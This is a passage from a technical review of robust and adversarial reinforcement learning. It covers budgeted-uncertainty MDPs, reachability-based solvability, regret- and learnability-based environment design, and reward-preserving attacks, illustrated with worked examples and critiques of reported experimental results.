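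The adaptive problem is nevertheless the easier one to solve. Mannor and colleagues add the remaining budget $d$ to the state and work backwards from the last step:

$$v_t(s,d)=\max_a\ \min\Bigl\{q_t(s,d,a,P^0),\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_s}q_t(s,d-1,a,P)\Bigr\}$$

Here $P^0$ is the nominal model, and $q_t(s,d,a,P)$ is the reward of action $a$ plus the expected value of the next state when the transition follows $P$ and $d$ deviations remain. The adversary either keeps the nominal model and its full remaining budget, or deviates and uses up one deviation. When $d=0$, only the nominal term applies. Computation grows in proportion to $D$.

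Suppose the robot can use the passage in either direction, at 4.5 units per leg. An outdoor leg takes 4 units in still air and 5 in a storm. With $D=1$, the robot can start outdoors. If a storm hits on the way out, the adversary has used its budget, so the robot returns outdoors and gets home with 1 unit. If no storm has come, it returns through the passage and gets home with 1.5. Taking the passage both ways always leaves 1 unit, so the robot never does worse by starting outdoors. With $D=2$, a storm on the way out could be followed by another on the way back, and the robot could end up with 0.5 units. It should then use the passage both ways.

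This policy requires the robot to know whether a storm has occurred. Grand-Clément considers that a major departure from ordinary robust planning, in which the agent sees only states and actions. The agent can rarely tell from a single transition which probabilities produced it, unless the outcome was impossible under the nominal model. Mannor and colleagues point to deviations that are obvious when they happen, such as a storm or a market crash, and to outcomes that would be very unlikely without a deviation. In the second case, they suggest adding one or two to the budget to allow for ordinary events that look like deviations.

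The simulation follows a shop for 100 days. About 10 customers arrive on a normal day and 20 during a rush, which the model treats as a deviation. A normal day brings 20 or more customers only about once in 290 days, so the shop can recognise a rush fairly reliably. Over 100,000 simulated runs, a budget near the expected number of rushes earned about as much as the best policy for a planner who knew how likely rushes were. Budgets of 0 and 100 both earned less. These are average profits under random rushes, so they show how much profit caution gives up, not how the policies perform in the worst case. Choosing a good budget also requires some knowledge of how often rushes happen.

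The non-adaptive problem is NP-hard, even if the alternatives in each state lie on a line segment. Mannor and colleagues show that it becomes tractable when only the rewards are uncertain, but the optimal policy may have to randomise. For example, if there are two exits worth 1 each and the adversary can reduce one of them to 0, choosing by coin flip guarantees an expected reward of 1/2, whereas any fixed choice guarantees only 0.

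Randomising may be unacceptable when a policy assigns medical treatments or drives a car. In *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty*, Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024) show that finding the best robust deterministic policy is NP-hard, even with two time periods and a single reward that may deviate. For that case, they give an efficient algorithm that finds a policy with nearly a fifth of the best achievable guarantee. For longer tasks with more deviations, no efficient algorithm can achieve any fixed fraction unless P = NP. When two transition probabilities may deviate, even deciding whether any deterministic policy guarantees more than zero is NP-hard.

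### Counting the possibilities that remain

Adding the remaining budget to the state works because it captures everything about the past that affects the adversary's future options. *Robust MDPs with k-rectangular uncertainty* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2016) extends this idea to other coupled sets. An uncertainty set is k-rectangular if, for any group of states the agent has yet to visit, there are at most $k$ possibilities for the set of options the adversary has left there, depending on what it has done elsewhere. An ordinary s-rectangular set has $k=1$, because past choices don't restrict later ones, and a budget of $D$ deviations has $k=D+1$.

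The agent then needs to track only which of the $k$ sets applies. Grand-Clément shows that this multiplies the number of states by at most $k$, after which dynamic programming works as usual. The method assumes a task of fixed length in which the agent visits each state at most once and sees the adversary's choice after every action.

The windy bridge, with one wind direction for all ten cells, has $k=3$ because the wind on the remaining cells may still come from either side, must come from the left, or must come from the right. An agent that steps straight onto the bridge falls, because the adversary picks the direction after the agent's first lean. The agent is still certain to cross if it first feels the wind on safe ground, since the adversary has then committed to a direction.

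For physical parameters, $k$ can grow quickly. If a steady wind can have any strength between −1 and 1, no finite $k$ is enough, because there are infinitely many possible strengths. Restricting the wind to ten strengths gives $k=11$, one for each strength and one for the time before the robot has felt the wind. Three parameters with ten values each, as in the MuJoCo grid, give at least 1,001. Grand-Clément also warns about unions of several rectangular sets. Past observations might rule out any combination of these sets, so a union of ten could require $k=1{,}023$.

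## When a disturbed task can no longer be solved

Suppose the courier robot starts its round trip to the neighbouring building with only 8.5 units of charge, and the trip succeeds if it gets home before the battery runs out. Going outdoors both ways uses 8 units in any steady wind, but a per-step adversary can raise that to 10. Taking the covered passage both ways uses 9 units, which is the lowest use the robot can guarantee against this adversary. No policy is therefore certain to get the robot home, whereas with a full battery the adversary only made it too cautious.

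### Solvable tasks and unrecoverable states

A disturbed task is solvable if some policy reaches a stated level of return or success against the allowed adversary. A state is unrecoverable if no policy that starts there can still succeed. Both terms depend on the adversary and the required level. For example, the state of being at the dock with 8.5 units of charge is unrecoverable against a per-step adversary but not against a steady wind.

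Control engineers find such states by reachability analysis, the study of where a system can go and where a controller can keep it. Let $K_0$ contain every state that is not itself a failure, let $W$ be the set of disturbances, and let $f(s,a,w)$ be the next state after action $a$ under disturbance $w$. The viability recursion is

$$K_{n+1}=\{\,s\in K_n:\ \exists a\ \ \forall w\in W,\ \ f(s,a,w)\in K_n\,\}$$

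An algorithm can find the unrecoverable states by starting with all non-failure states and making repeated passes over them. Each pass keeps a state only if some action leads to a state not yet removed, whatever the disturbance. With finitely many states, the passes eventually stop removing any. The agent can avoid failure forever from the states that remain, and all the others are unrecoverable.

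For the courier, the calculation works backwards from home, where a charge of zero is enough. At the neighbouring building, the robot needs 4.5 units, because the passage uses 4.5 and an outdoor leg may use 5. At the dock, it needs another 4.5 units, or 9 in all.

A robot can avoid failure without completing its task, for example by staying at its dock so that it never runs out of charge. If the task is to reach a goal, the recursion starts from the goal states instead and adds each state from which some action leads into the set under every disturbance.

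So, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning*, give a corresponding definition for disturbances that stay fixed. They describe the environment by parameters $\theta$, which set the starting state, the dynamics and the failure states. A function $h_\theta$ is positive only in failure states, and

$$V(s;\theta)=\min_{\pi}\ \max_{k\ge 0}\ h_\theta(s_k)$$

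is its highest value along the trajectory under the best policy for that environment. A state and parameter together are feasible if $V(s;\theta)\le 0$. Exact solvers need a grid over all the state variables. With ten points per variable, a robot with 18 variables would need $10^{18}$ grid points, which is why researchers turn to reinforcement learning for an approximate answer.

### What a per-step guarantee implies

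A designer can ask for three different guarantees:

- **Changing disturbance:** one policy succeeds against every sequence of disturbances.
- **Fixed, hidden disturbance:** one policy succeeds against every disturbance that stays the same throughout.
- **Fixed, known disturbance:** for every such disturbance, some policy succeeds, and it may differ from one disturbance to the next.

Each guarantee implies the next weaker one. A per-step adversary can repeat the same disturbance at every step, so a policy that is safe against it is also safe against every fixed disturbance. If one policy works for every fixed disturbance, then each fixed disturbance has at least one policy that works.

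Neither implication holds in reverse. The 8.5-unit battery is enough in every steady wind but not in changing winds. On the windy bridge, each wind direction has a policy that is certain to cross, but no single policy is certain to cross in all of them without information about the wind. The definition that So and colleagues use gives the weakest of the three guarantees because it lets the policy depend on $\theta$. Showing that each environment is solvable on its own therefore does not show that one policy can solve them all.

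The claim that episode-level shifts preserve solvability is partly true. For the same set of disturbance values, holding the disturbance constant throughout an episode never makes a solvable task unsolvable. But if each street can have its own permanent wind, holding both winds constant does not help, and the robot needs 9 units even if it knows the winds in advance.

### How small risks add up

Suppose a robot has a 1 per cent chance of an unrecoverable slip at every step of a 1,000-step episode. It avoids a slip for the whole episode with probability $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004 per cent. If instead 1 per cent of episodes start in an environment where the task is impossible, and the rest carry no such risk, 99 per cent of episodes are solvable.

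This comparison assumes that slips are independent, that every step is equally exposed, and that the robot can neither avoid nor undo a slip. Changing any of these assumptions greatly changes the result.

| When a slip is fatal | Chance of surviving 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| 1% chance at every step, independently | 0.004% |
| The same chance, but on only 10 exposed steps | 90% |
| 1% chance of a slip at every step, but only two in a row are fatal | 91% |
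| The robot slips at every step on one day in 100, and never otherwise | 99% |

In the last row, the average chance of a slip is still 1 per cent per step, but the slips share one cause.

The two original figures also describe very different levels of risk. A fatal event with a 1 per cent chance at each of 1,000 steps would occur ten times on average if the episode could continue after it, compared with 0.01 times for the bad draw. For 99 per cent of episodes to avoid the fatal event, its per-step chance would have to be about 0.001 per cent.

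The calculation also does not depend on how often an adversary chooses. If an episode-level adversary picks a slippery floor with a 1 per cent chance of a fatal slip at every step, the chance of completing the episode is the same 0.004 per cent. If it may choose an impossible environment, it will do so in every episode, not just 1 per cent of them. The figure of 99 per cent solvable episodes therefore applies to domain randomization, not to an adversary.

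### Three reasons an agent may not reach the goal

If an agent never reaches its goal, the task may be impossible, training may have missed a policy that would succeed, or the agent may have learned that staying away from the goal is safer. The success rate is zero in all three cases, but they need different remedies.

The worst-case objective can't be used to choose a policy if the uncertainty set includes an impossible environment. Suppose a car is 40 metres behind another and closing at 20 metres per second. It must decelerate by at least 5 metres per second squared to avoid a crash, which is possible on dry tarmac but not on ice. If the uncertainty set includes this situation on ice, every policy has the same worst case, a crash. Using a similar example with a snowstorm, So and colleagues point out that an agent trained only on impossible settings never learns to drive in good weather.

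The learning signal can also disappear when the task is still solvable. Suppose an agent earns a reward only after ten correct left-or-right choices in a row. If it acts at random, it succeeds about once in 1,000 episodes. If a disturbance forces a detour that requires 20 correct choices, the first success takes about a million episodes on average, though a policy that has learned the detour still succeeds every time. Schott and colleagues likewise distinguish this loss of feedback from attacks that defeat even an optimal policy adapted to them.

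They also illustrate avoidance with a small grid-world. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner. Reaching the goal in the top-left corner gives a reward of 1, and certain other cells end the episode with a reward of −1. Without disturbances, every move takes the agent to the cell it intends. The adversary may shift probability from the intended cell to others, within a limit that depends on how far it displaces the agent. Ordinary value iteration finds a path to the goal, but robust value iteration with a fairly large uncertainty set avoids that path.

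The rewards explain why this can be optimal. If we ignore the discount, an attempt that reaches the goal with worst-case probability $q$ and otherwise ends in a trap is worth $q-(1-q)=2q-1$. If the agent can wait somewhere safe, waiting is worth 0, so it should stay away whenever $q$ is below 1/2. For example, if the path passes ten dangerous cells and the adversary can cause a fatal slip with probability 0.1 at each, then $q$ is about 0.35. Waiting is then optimal, even though the agent could still reach the goal about one time in three. If the reward for reaching the goal were 9 instead of 1, trying would be worthwhile for any $q$ above 0.1.

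Schott and colleagues call the robust policy excessively conservative, and their own method, which limits how much an attack may reduce the return, reaches the goal. But they don't report a worst-case probability of success for the path, so we can't tell from the example whether the goal was unreachable or just not worth the risk. They also compute the robust policy by penalizing the adversary for shifting probability instead of strictly limiting the shift, so the policy only approximately solves the robust problem.

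### Evidence on unstable training

Training against a learning adversary is difficult even when the task is solvable. Each time the adversary improves, the agent faces a different environment, and what it has learned may stop working. In *UACER*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to make training more stable by giving the agent and the adversary several critics each. To encourage exploration, their method at first favours actions on which the critics disagree, but this preference fades as training continues.

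They test it on four simulated tasks in which the adversary pushes a pole or a robot's body at every step. Two are especially hard to learn. In one, a cart must swing a pole upright and earns a reward only near the goal. In the other, a one-legged robot must hop. The comparison includes RARL and three later variants. MixedNE-LD adds noise to the search for a solution, CAT strengthens the adversary on a schedule, and QARL starts with a less rational adversary. SAC, the underlying learning algorithm, trains without an adversary.

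Wu and colleagues measure stability by the average percentage drop in return from one evaluation to the next. After training, they freeze each agent and train a new adversary against it. All figures are averages over five runs.

| Method | Drop, cart and pole | Drop, hopper | Return against new adversary, cart and pole | Return against new adversary, hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no adversary | 60.5% | 33.4% | not tested | not tested |
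| RARL | 56.4% | 30.2% | 107.4 | 14.3 |
| MixedNE-LD | 88.3% | 36.2% | 0.0 | 15.2 |
| CAT | 56.9% | 32.3% | 0.0 | 9.5 |
| QARL | 35.7% | 35.6% | 111.4 | 9.4 |
| UACER | 17.4% | 27.9% | 334.8 | 96.6 |

On the cart and pole, MixedNE-LD and CAT score zero in every run. UACER scores 334.8 under the same limit on the adversary's force, so a policy exists that can cope with at least a strong learned adversary, and the other two methods failed to find or keep one.

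RARL probably failed in a similar way, despite its average of 107.4. The paper reports 107.4 ± 182.7 and labels the second number a standard error. That label must be wrong, because returns on this task are never negative, and the standard error of five non-negative numbers cannot exceed their average. If 182.7 is a standard deviation, one or two runs probably learned something and the rest learned almost nothing.

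The drops in return during training are weaker evidence against adversaries. On the cart and pole, SAC's return falls by 60.5 per cent between evaluations, slightly more than RARL's, although SAC has no adversary. Much of the instability on these two tasks therefore comes from the tasks or the learning algorithm. On the other two, a walker and a cheetah, RARL's drops exceed SAC's by only 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points, less than the spread between runs.

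Even UACER depends on limiting the adversary. Wu and colleagues cap the adversary's force separately for each task, at 0.005 for the pole and 1.0 for the robots, to prevent what they call "catastrophic policy collapse". Their comparison shows that better training can recover performance on a solvable task, but it does not show how UACER would perform against a stronger adversary.

### Impossible environments chosen in advance

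An episode-level adversary can make a task impossible with a single choice if the uncertainty set contains an environment where the task can't be solved. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) demonstrate this with mazes in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. Before each episode, an adversary places the agent, the goal and the obstacles. The goal and obstacles then stay fixed while the agent, which sees only the area near it, searches for the goal.

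Their baseline is a minimax adversary, which tries to minimise the agent's return. It learns to wall off the goal, since that is the easiest way to do so. Agents trained against it do not solve longer mazes than agents trained with domain randomization. Fixing the environment in advance did not keep the task solvable, because the adversary could still choose an unsolvable maze.

PAIRED, the method from Dennis and colleagues, trains the adversary to maximize the agent's regret instead of minimizing its return. Regret is the difference between the best return possible in an environment and the return the agent gets there. If the goal is walled off, no agent can reach it, so regret is zero. The following example from Dennis and colleagues compares the two objectives.

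| Policy | Return in environment 1 | Return in environment 2 | Lowest return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 100 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

No policy succeeds in environment 2, but the worst-case objective still selects A, which does one unit better than B there and 100 units worse in environment 1. Minimising the largest regret selects B.

The best possible return is usually unknown, so PAIRED estimates it with a second agent, the antagonist:

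1. The adversary builds an environment.
2. The agent and the antagonist each make several attempts at it.
3. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the agent's average return.
4. The agent learns to reduce this difference, while the adversary and the antagonist learn to increase it.

If faster solutions earn more reward, the adversary does best by choosing the easiest environment that the antagonist can solve but the agent cannot. As the agent improves, the adversary has to find harder environments.

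Dennis and colleagues then test the agents on mazes that people designed, with ten attempts for each of five training runs. In a labyrinth, PAIRED's agents succeed in 40 per cent of attempts, minimax agents in 10 per cent and domain-randomized agents in none. In a harder maze, PAIRED's agents succeed in 18 per cent and the others in none. Regret helps, but even PAIRED's agents fail in most attempts at these two mazes, although both are solvable.

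They also prove that minimising the largest regret selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible. The proof requires the gap in return between success and failure to be larger than the differences in return within either group. It also assumes that a single policy can succeed in every solvable environment. This assumption is the guarantee for a fixed, hidden disturbance, restricted to the solvable environments, and it can fail even if each of those environments has a successful policy of its own.

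### Later criticism of regret

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) describes a set of mazes in which no single policy can solve every maze. Two of them are T-shaped and look identical to the agent, but the goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. The agent receives a reward of 1 for the correct turn and −1 for the wrong one. Its best option is to turn at random, which gives an average reward of 0 and a regret of 1 in each of the two mazes. The other mazes look different and give a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal, so their regret is at most 0.9.

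An adversary that maximises regret will keep choosing the two T-mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn. The agent may therefore never learn to solve the ordinary mazes, even though doing so would not affect its behaviour in the T-mazes. Beukman and colleagues propose fixing the agent's behaviour in situations that can arise in the highest-regret environments, then minimising the largest regret across the others. Repeating this step preserves the original guarantee and lets the agent keep learning in the remaining environments.

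Regret is also hard to estimate. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, a 2023 paper, reports that PAIRED needed changes, including bonuses for more random behaviour, to perform comparably to methods that replay useful earlier environments. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found problems with those methods too. In *No Regrets*, they examined the two standard estimates of regret in a simulated robot-navigation task. One compares the best return so far with the return the agent expects, and the other averages the cases in which the agent did better than expected. Across 2,500 environments, neither reliably identified the ones the agent could solve only some of the time. As a result, agents spent much of their training on environments they had already mastered.

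Rutherford and colleagues instead score an environment by its learnability, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of attempts in which the agent succeeds. The score is highest at $p=1/2$ and is zero when the agent always succeeds or always fails. Training on high-scoring environments outperformed the regret-based methods in four sets of tasks. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) adds that learnability, unlike regret, can be computed without the optimal policy, which is generally unavailable.

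Learnability excludes impossible environments, but it also excludes solvable ones that the agent has not yet solved. An agent that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts will fail all of its first ten attempts 99 per cent of the time, and the environment will then score zero. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) explicitly makes the same compromise. Its regret estimate can be too high for unsolvable environments, so it gives a score of zero to any environment that the agent has never solved.

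If the dynamics are deterministic, one safe run proves that an environment is feasible, but an unsafe run may only mean that the policy was poor. Feasibility-Guided Exploration, the method of So and colleagues, therefore trains a classifier on a mixture of environments already proven feasible and results from the current policy. Suppose the two sources contribute equally at a proven environment where the current policy succeeds 20 per cent of the time. The classifier's target there is $0.5\times1+0.5\times0.2=0.6$, so a threshold of 0.5 still marks the environment as feasible. In an impossible environment, neither source contains a success, so the target is zero.

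The agent then trains on three kinds of environment: ordinary samples, ones it has not yet handled safely, and ones it once solved but now handles badly. The aim is a policy that stays safe on the largest possible feasible subset. So and colleagues report over 50 per cent more coverage than the best earlier method on difficult starting conditions in MuJoCo. However, the guarantee no longer covers the whole uncertainty set the designer specified. Their policy is also given $\theta$, so the problem of the two T-mazes does not arise.

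### When a per-step adversary leaves a task solvable

A task can still be solvable under a per-step adversary if the disturbances are small. The courier robot's outdoor trip uses at most $8+2\delta$ units of charge if the wind can change freely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. With 8.5 units, the robot is certain to get home as long as $\delta$ is at most 0.25.

In some tasks, the size of the disturbance matters but how often the adversary chooses it does not. Suppose a robot drives along a path that extends 50 centimetres to either side of its centre line. At each step, the robot can steer up to 3 centimetres sideways, and the wind can push it up to 2. Even at the edge, the robot can steer inwards by more than the wind pushes it out, so the viability recursion removes no part of the path.

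If the wind can push 4 centimetres per step, the kept region shrinks by 1 centimetre on each side with every pass and eventually disappears. Both the adversary and a steady wind of the same strength can then force the robot off the path in about 50 steps. On an endless path, the robot can withstand at most 3 centimetres per step from either kind of adversary, but it can withstand 4 if the path takes only 40 steps and it starts in the centre.

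In an experiment by Dennis and colleagues, either a minimax adversary or PAIRED's adversary applies torques to the joints of a simulated hopper at every step. Over 300 training iterations, the adversary's maximum strength rises from a tenth of the agent's to equal the agent's. Once the minimax adversary reaches full strength, the agent's return falls to zero and stays there. PAIRED's adversary keeps the task solvable because it gets no reward for making the task impossible. In later tests with different masses and friction, PAIRED's agents are more robust than the minimax agents.

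Dennis and colleagues conclude that the full-strength minimax adversary can make the task unsolvable. A return of zero alone does not show this, since training might have failed on a solvable task. But an adversary as strong as the agent could cancel every command if it knew the command in advance, leaving the agent with no control over the hopper. An adversary with half that strength could cancel at most half of the agent's maximum torque, and whether the remaining half is enough to hop depends on the robot.

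## Adversaries limited in how much damage they may do

The same force can do more harm in some situations than in others, so capping an adversary's force does not cap the harm it does. A gust that drains a little of the courier robot's charge on an open street could knock it off a narrow bridge. Some researchers therefore limit the damage itself, such as how much the adversary may reduce the return or how often it may win.

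### Making force expensive

An older and simpler way to limit the adversary is to penalize it for large disturbances. SC-RARL, which Ma and colleagues published in 2018 and Schott and colleagues cite, subtracts this penalty from what the adversary gains by lowering the agent's return. Suppose a disturbance of strength 1 lowers the return by 4 and a disturbance of strength 3 lowers it by 9. With a penalty of 2 per unit of strength, the adversary gains 2 from the small disturbance and 3 from the large one, so it chooses the large one. With a penalty of 3 per unit, it gains 1 and 0, so it chooses the small one.

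*Taming the Adversary* (2026) uses a related measure, the ratio of the agent's cost to the size of the disturbance. In this example the ratio is 4 for the small push and 3 for the large one, so an adversary that maximised it would choose the small push.

Neither measure makes the bridge safe. If a push of strength 0.5 is enough to knock the agent off, and the agent loses 10 by falling, the adversary gains 9 under the lower penalty and 8.5 under the higher one, and the ratio of loss to strength is 20. Penalizing force can steer the adversary towards the places where a small push does the most harm.

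Adversary curricula instead adjust attack strength to the agent's progress. Schott and colleagues describe one, A2P-SAC, which strengthens attacks when the agent is doing well and weakens them when training becomes unstable. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) lets the adversary grow stronger and instead changes how the agent learns. On four simulated tasks, its agent's return rises steadily, while the returns of other methods often fluctuate or rise more slowly. If each agent trains against its own adversary, as is usual, the steadier rise may partly reflect a weaker adversary.

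### Reward-preserving attacks

Any single strength for the whole environment is likely to be too weak on open ground or too strong on the bridge. Schott and colleagues therefore set the limit separately for each state and action. Let $Q^*_0(s,a)$ be the best return the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ of the nominal environment. Let $Q^*_{\text{worst}}(s,a)$ be the best it can expect against the strongest allowed adversary, and $Q^*_\xi(s,a)$ the best it can expect under a particular attack $\xi$. The attack is $\alpha$-reward-preserving if, for every state and action,

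$$Q^*_\xi(s,a)\ \ge\ Q^*_{\text{worst}}(s,a)+\alpha\,\bigl[Q^*_0(s,a)-Q^*_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\bigr]$$

A policy adapted to the attack must still be able to achieve at least the worst-case value plus a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap between the worst-case and nominal values. If the nominal value is 10, the worst-case value is 2 and $\alpha=0.6$, this minimum is $2+0.6\times8=6.8$. The limit has no effect at $\alpha=0$, and at $\alpha=1$ the attack may not lower the best achievable return.

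These values cover the rest of the episode, so small harms cannot add up to more than the limit. Suppose crossing a ten-cell bridge is worth 1, and the strongest adversary can reduce that to 0. With $\alpha=0.6$, the adversary must leave the agent at least a 60 per cent chance of crossing. If it spreads its attacks evenly, it can cause a fall with a probability of about 5 per cent on each cell. The fixed limit of 10 per cent per cell in the previous section's example left only a 35 per cent chance of crossing.

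An adversary limited in this way can still choose unrealistic disturbances. On the courier's round trip, the outdoor route leaves 2 units of charge in still air and 0 against a per-step adversary. With $\alpha=0.6$, the adversary must leave 1.2 units, which it can do with a headwind of 0.4 on each leg. A steady wind cannot be a headwind in both directions, so some pessimism remains. The limit can also exclude disturbances that do happen. In the example with values of 10 and 2, it would exclude a worn motor that lowered the achievable return to 5, however common such wear is.

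### When a safer route becomes preferable

The choice of $\alpha$ also decides how much nominal return the agent will give up for safety. If the adversary always does as much damage as it may, each option is worth $\alpha$ times its nominal value plus $1-\alpha$ times its worst-case value. An option that is worse in the nominal environment but better in the worst case becomes preferable when

$$\text{gain in the worst case}\ >\ \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\times\text{loss in the nominal environment}$$

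On the round trip, the covered passage leaves 1 unit in any weather, which is 1 more than the outdoor route leaves in the worst case and 1 less than it leaves in still air. With $\alpha=0.6$ the right-hand side is 1.5, and the robot should go outdoors. With $\alpha=0.4$ it is about 0.67, and the robot should take the passage. The two routes are equally good at $\alpha=0.5$.

Schott and colleagues add a correction term because the adversary cannot always use its full allowance at every state and action at once. The term's sign appears to be wrong in the condition as they state it. The safer option should become more attractive if an attack has to leave it with more than the minimum, as the steps of their proof imply, but the stated condition makes it less attractive.

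If the strongest adversary can ruin every option equally, no route is better than another in the worst case, and the agent has no reason to switch routes. Schott and colleagues prove that the best nominal policy then remains the best policy under the strongest reward-preserving attack. Training can still teach the agent to recover from disturbances along its usual route, which they call local robustness, but not to prefer safer routes, which they call global robustness. The agent can learn global robustness only if the original uncertainty set is small enough to leave some routes safer than others.

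### Setting the strength with a learned critic

To find all attacks that respect the limit, an algorithm would have to solve a full planning problem for every candidate. Schott and colleagues instead split each attack into a direction and a magnitude. An existing attack method supplies the direction. In their main experiment, this is the change in the agent's observation that leads it towards actions its critic rates as poor. A second kind of critic, trained to predict the return under attacks of different magnitudes, then limits the strength:

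1. It estimates the return from the current state with no attacks and with attacks at full strength.
2. With $\alpha=0.6$, the threshold is 0.6 times the first estimate plus 0.4 times the second.
3. For 40 magnitudes, each three quarters of the one before, it estimates the return if that magnitude applies now and reward-preserving attacks follow.
4. The largest magnitude whose estimate stays above the threshold becomes the limit for that state.

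The algorithm draws the actual magnitude from an exponential distribution with a 1 per cent chance of exceeding the limit, so the average attack is about a fifth as strong as the limit allows.

The definition refers to the best policy for each attack, which is unknown during training, so the critic instead predicts the return of a slightly older copy of the agent. If the agent performs badly under an attack that a better policy could handle, the critic predicts a low return and the algorithm weakens the attack. The limit therefore adjusts to the agent's current ability, much as a curriculum does, and does not establish whether the task is still solvable.

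### The half-cheetah experiment

Schott and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah-v5, a simulated two-legged runner. They took an agent trained with SAC for 20 million steps without attacks and trained it for another 30 million steps with disturbed observations, using three random seeds for each setting. Values of $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.7 gave good returns across all test magnitudes, and 0.6 gave the best.

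They compared this agent with others trained at one fixed magnitude or at magnitudes drawn uniformly from a range. Agents trained at a fixed magnitude did well near that magnitude and worse elsewhere. Uniform draws made agents more broadly robust, but the agent with $\alpha=0.6$ had higher returns both with and without attacks. Results were similar for two other ways of choosing the direction, although agents tuned to a particular magnitude sometimes did slightly better there.

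This comparison does not show that adapting the strength to the state caused the improvement. The maximum limit was 0.3, so even where the critic allowed the most, the average attack was about 0.065, compared with 0.15 for a uniform draw from 0 to 0.3. The reward-preserving agent trained mostly on weak attacks, with occasional ones as strong as 0.5, and that mixture might help by itself. Drawing attack strengths from the same exponential distribution in every state would separate the two explanations. Schott and colleagues also tuned three settings for their own method but only the magnitude for the alternatives.

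They tested attacks on the dynamics only in the small grid-world from the previous section, with $\alpha=0.3$, and left larger experiments of this kind to future work. Only the theory and this one small example therefore support the claim that reward-preserving attacks make per-step adversaries less pessimistic about dynamics.

### Controlling how often the adversary wins

A designer can also measure damage over many episodes and adjust the difficulty when the adversary wins too often. In *Curriculum-Based Adversarial Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Quad-Copter Landing*, Nguyen, Kotala and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated drone and a robot arm on a ship to meet in mid-air. The drone had to stay within half a metre of a point above the arm's tip for three seconds. A learned adversary controlled the wind, which also rocked the ship. A filter also limited how quickly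 the adversary could change the wind, and the simulator added random turbulence.

The target was for the adversary to win 30 per cent of episodes, give or take 10 percentage points. If it won less than 20 per cent of a batch, the simulator increased the turbulence by 5 per cent, and if it won more than 40 per cent, the simulator reduced the turbulence by 5 per cent. This rule changed only the random part of the wind. A separate cap limited the total wind speed at each of four training stages, the first two of which had no wind. Training moved to the next stage when a running average of the success rate passed 60 per cent and went back a stage when it fell below 30 per cent.

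The rule did not hold the adversary's win rate at 30 per cent until the end of training. The drone and arm finished with a success rate of 90.8 per cent, so the adversary was winning less than 10 per cent of episodes, probably because turbulence had reached the maximum for the final stage.

Even a steady 30 per cent win rate for the adversary would not show that each episode was solvable, because the same rate would result if 30 per cent of episodes were impossible and the rest were trivially easy. Nguyen and colleagues write that the adversary must search for the "threshold of solvability", but their adversary earns a reward for every failure, including unavoidable ones, and the rule responds only to the number of failures.

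The baseline was domain randomization, which here meant replacing the learned wind with random gusts. Each method had ten training runs. Training covered sea states up to 5 on the scale sailors use for wave height, and the tests went up to 10.

| Sea state in the test | Median success, adversarial training | Median success, domain randomization |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.5% | 95.4% |
| 4 | 96.3% | 95.9% |
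| 5 | 94.0% | 94.3% |
| 7 | 83.2% | 82.6% |
| 8 | 79.3% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 60.0% | 45.9% |

The two methods are nearly equal up to sea state 7, and adversarial training is about 14 points better at sea states 8 and 10. The paper's abstract gives a gain of up to 16 per cent at sea state 10, which does not match these medians. The adversarially trained pair also crashed less in the roughest seas. It was more cautious and took a few seconds longer to make the catch, but it ran out of time in fewer than 3 per cent of episodes.

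A third set of agents trained only at sea state 4, with no adversary and no curriculum. In the roughest seas, their median success fell between those of the other two sets, so random gusts produced worse results there than no randomisation. Part of the 14-point gap may therefore come from the random gusts hurting performance. The learned wind and the automatic adjustment of turbulence were always used together, so the gain cannot be credited to either one alone.

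### Driving scenarios with a way out

*From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) limits its adversary to traffic scenarios that a driver can still resolve. Without this limit, the adversary could steer another vehicle straight into the side of the agent's car. The adversary starts from recorded traffic, proposes 32 new paths for one nearby vehicle, and selects a plausible one that is likely to make the current driving policy crash. It is an episode-level adversary because it picks the path before the episode starts.

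Mei and colleagues count a scenario as solvable if a single rule-based expert can avoid a collision and complete at least 85 per cent of the route. They then fine-tune the generator on pairs of paths, one that the expert handled and one that it did not, so that it produces more paths the expert can handle. The number of paths the expert could not handle fell from 606, about 4 per cent of those tested, to 20. The scenarios stayed about as dangerous, with an average minimum time to collision of 0.58 seconds before and after fine-tuning.

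The expert's verdict can be wrong in both directions. The expert may crash where a better driver would not, which removes a useful scenario. It also knows the future movements of all other vehicles, so if a car is about to pull out from behind a lorry, it can brake before anyone could see the car. A scenario that can only be resolved with this foresight will therefore pass the test. Passing shows that an agent can resolve the scenario if it knows the fixed disturbance in advance, but not necessarily if it has to discover it.

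| Training scenarios | Crash rate in normal traffic | Crash rate in adversarial traffic | Steps to a crash rate below 16% in normal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.65% | 40.31% | not reached |
| Unrestricted attacks | 15.95% | 35.77% | 950,002 |
| Resolvable attacks | 14.79% | 33.27% | 692,842 |
| Resolvable attacks, hardest scenarios first | 11.80% | 31.37% | 564,274 |

The second and third rows differ only in the generator. Restricting the generator lowered the crash rate by 1.2 percentage points in normal traffic and 2.5 in adversarial traffic, while the reported spreads for these results range from 1.3 to 2.6 points. It also reduced the training steps needed to reach the threshold by 27 per cent in normal traffic, but by only 6 per cent for a similar threshold in adversarial traffic. These benefits are modest, perhaps because 96 per cent of the original generator's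 paths were already resolvable.

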